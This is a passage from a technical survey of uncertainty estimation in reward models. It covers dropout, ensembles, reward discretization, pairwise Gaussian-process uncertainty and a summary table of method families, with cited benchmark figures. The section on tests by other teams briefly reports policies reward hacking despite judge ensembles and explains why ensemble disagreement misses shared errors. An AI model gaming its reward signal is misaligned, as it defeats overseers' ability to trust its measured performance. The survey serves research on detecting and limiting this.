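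An older experiment fits this picture. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, compared ensembles with dropout in the last layer on simulated control tasks. A program chose pairs of recorded clips by disagreement (the variance of the votes) or by information gain, a simulated rater preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and a policy then learned from the fitted reward. A score of 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward, and 0 matches random behavior. The averages in the last row are over the five main tasks, with three seeds each:

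| Task | Random pairs | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Running | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |
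| Average | 87.1 | 97.5 | 102.3 | 71.9 | 69.4 |

Dropout beat random choice in one of its ten entries. Ensemble disagreement beat random choice on four of the five tasks. Shin and colleagues write in their discussion that it did so on all five, but their table shows random pairs well ahead on merging traffic. They also ran eleven other tasks, which are weaker evidence because, as they found, a policy trained on a constant reward does nearly as well on most of them as one trained on the true reward.

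Dropout does better in other comparisons. In the benchmark by Pan and colleagues, it had a lower R² than an ensemble, but on PKU-SafeRLHF its squared error was also lower, at 0.073 against 0.110. In *RewardUQ*, dropout was competitive with the LoRA ensemble when both started from general models.

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, apply dropout to finished reward models for another purpose. They object that reward models assign different scores to equally good answers. Asked to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019, the tennis players Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct, but one popular reward model scored them at −1.3 and −19.3, and put a player who had won nothing above Farah. The remedy is to group responses whose rewards are probably close. Four passes with dropout give each reward a standard deviation, and two responses can share a group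 if

$$P\bigl(|r_i - r_j| < \Delta\bigr) > p^*,$$

where the reward difference is Gaussian and Δ and p* are settings. Each group then gets a whole number as its reward.

On a benchmark with several correct answers per prompt, grouping raised the share of equally good pairs that the four reward models treated as ties. For one model, that share rose from 41% to 79%, but its ability to tell good answers from bad fell from 97% to 83%. Averaging the four dropout scores without grouping didn't help. The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO, which took about 15% longer with grouping. Grouped rewards did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and were never significantly worse. With one reward model, average accuracy on mathematics fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one of three runs collapsed, but this drop did not count as significant.

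It is doubtful that the dropout uncertainty explains the improvement. For example, suppose two rewards are 6 points apart, with Δ = 10 and p* = 0.8, as in the experiments with that first reward model. The probability that the rewards differ by less than Δ is 0.92 if each has a standard deviation of 2, so the responses can share a group, but it falls to 0.70 if each has a standard deviation of 5, so they stay apart. More uncertainty therefore makes the method treat the responses as more different, which is the opposite of what one would want. A fixed threshold on the reward gap, without dropout, would group at least as many pairs, but Viswanathan and colleagues did not try it. They found, to their surprise, that more dropout samples brought no improvement.

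### Uncertainty about a pair

All these methods attach an error bar to a single response, whose reward has an arbitrary zero point. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, argue that such an error bar is ill-defined when the data are comparisons. Their model reads both responses together and predicts the reward difference, so no constant is left free. The last layer is an approximate Gaussian process, built from random cosine features φ of the backbone's output. The model divides its predicted difference by

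$$u = \sqrt{1+\lambda\,\varphi^\top\Sigma\,\varphi},$$

where Σ is a Laplace covariance that keeps the weights $w_i$ which *RewardUQ* sets to 1. Cosines are bounded, so a trend in the training data can't carry the reward upwards forever, as it can with a linear head. A limit on how far each layer can stretch its input helps the network preserve distances between inputs.

On RewardBench and RM-Bench, accuracy fell as the uncertainty u rose. Uncertainty was also higher on these benchmarks than on data like the training set, even among pairs with similar predicted reward differences, so u does not just reflect a small predicted difference. Uncertain pairs can be sent to a slower language model that reasons before it judges, such as DeepSeek-R1, which gets 78.9% of RM-Bench's hard pairs right, compared with 46.6% for a leading reward model. Sending uncertain pairs to such a judge improved both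 accuracy and the trained policies more than sending the same number of random pairs, a control that few studies of uncertainty include. The drawback is that a group of eight responses requires 28 pairwise comparisons.

### Tests by other teams

Outside researchers have scrutinized ensembles more than other methods, and the newer results, such as those of Ono and colleagues, are mixed. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, using judges from four model families (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral) did not prevent reward hacking.

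*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) uses geometry to explain why disagreement between ensemble members misses the errors they all share. Disagreement can also be large when the ensemble's average is exactly right, as when three members' errors on a response are +2, −1 and −1.

Adding members to an ensemble helps only a little when their errors are correlated. If every error has variance 1 and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error over k members is ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. With ρ = 0.5, that is 0.60 for five members and 0.525 for twenty, and it never falls below 0.5. Twenty heads on one backbone may well have correlated errors.

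Other teams have tested distributional preference learning and found modest gains in safety and in detecting disputed pairs. The evidence for PURM, URM, UARM and IRPM comes mainly from the teams that proposed them. Each team chose its own baselines and settings, and *RewardUQ* includes none of the four methods.

### The method families side by side

In the table, "ordinary" means exact backpropagation through the training loss, and costs are relative to a single-score reward model.

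| Family | What is trained | Gradient | Extra cost | Uncertainty measured | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | One layer on frozen features | Ordinary | One matrix | Epistemic, within the features | Best ranking score in most settings of *RewardUQ* |
| Laplace over adapters | One LoRA adapter | Ordinary | A gradient for every response scored | Epistemic, near one solution | Higher gold reward in best-of-n, with one small proxy (Yang and colleagues) |
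| Separate ensemble | Several whole models | Ordinary | Multiplies training and scoring | Epistemic, except shared errors | Gains with human labels, largest with separate pretraining (Eisenstein and colleagues) |
| Many small heads | Heads on a shared backbone | Ordinary | Small | Epistemic, within the features | About a tenth of the labels, with simulated raters (Dwaracherla and colleagues) |
| Dropout | One network | Ordinary, with random units off | Several passes | Epistemic in theory, doubtful in practice | Competitive from general backbones in *RewardUQ* |
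| Pairwise Gaussian process | Backbone and last layer | Ordinary | One pass per pair | Epistemic, about the preference | Beat random choice of pairs for a judge (Xu, Lu and colleagues) |
| Mean and variance from comparisons | A second output | Exact formula or pathwise | Almost none | Aleatoric, weakly identified | PURM's higher peak in PPO (Sun and colleagues) |
| Categorical scores from comparisons | A probability for each score | Exact sum | Almost none | Aleatoric | Harmful response preferred in 13% of pairs instead of 25% (Siththaranjan and colleagues) |
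| Quantiles from ratings | Several quantiles | Ordinary, with pinball loss | Ratings and a held-out set | Mostly aleatoric | Lowest errors on the more certain half (Pan and colleagues) |
| Sampled written judgments | A language model that writes critiques | Score-function | Text generation for every score | Variation between critiques | 77.1% accuracy against 71.6% for Bradley–Terry (Song and colleagues) |
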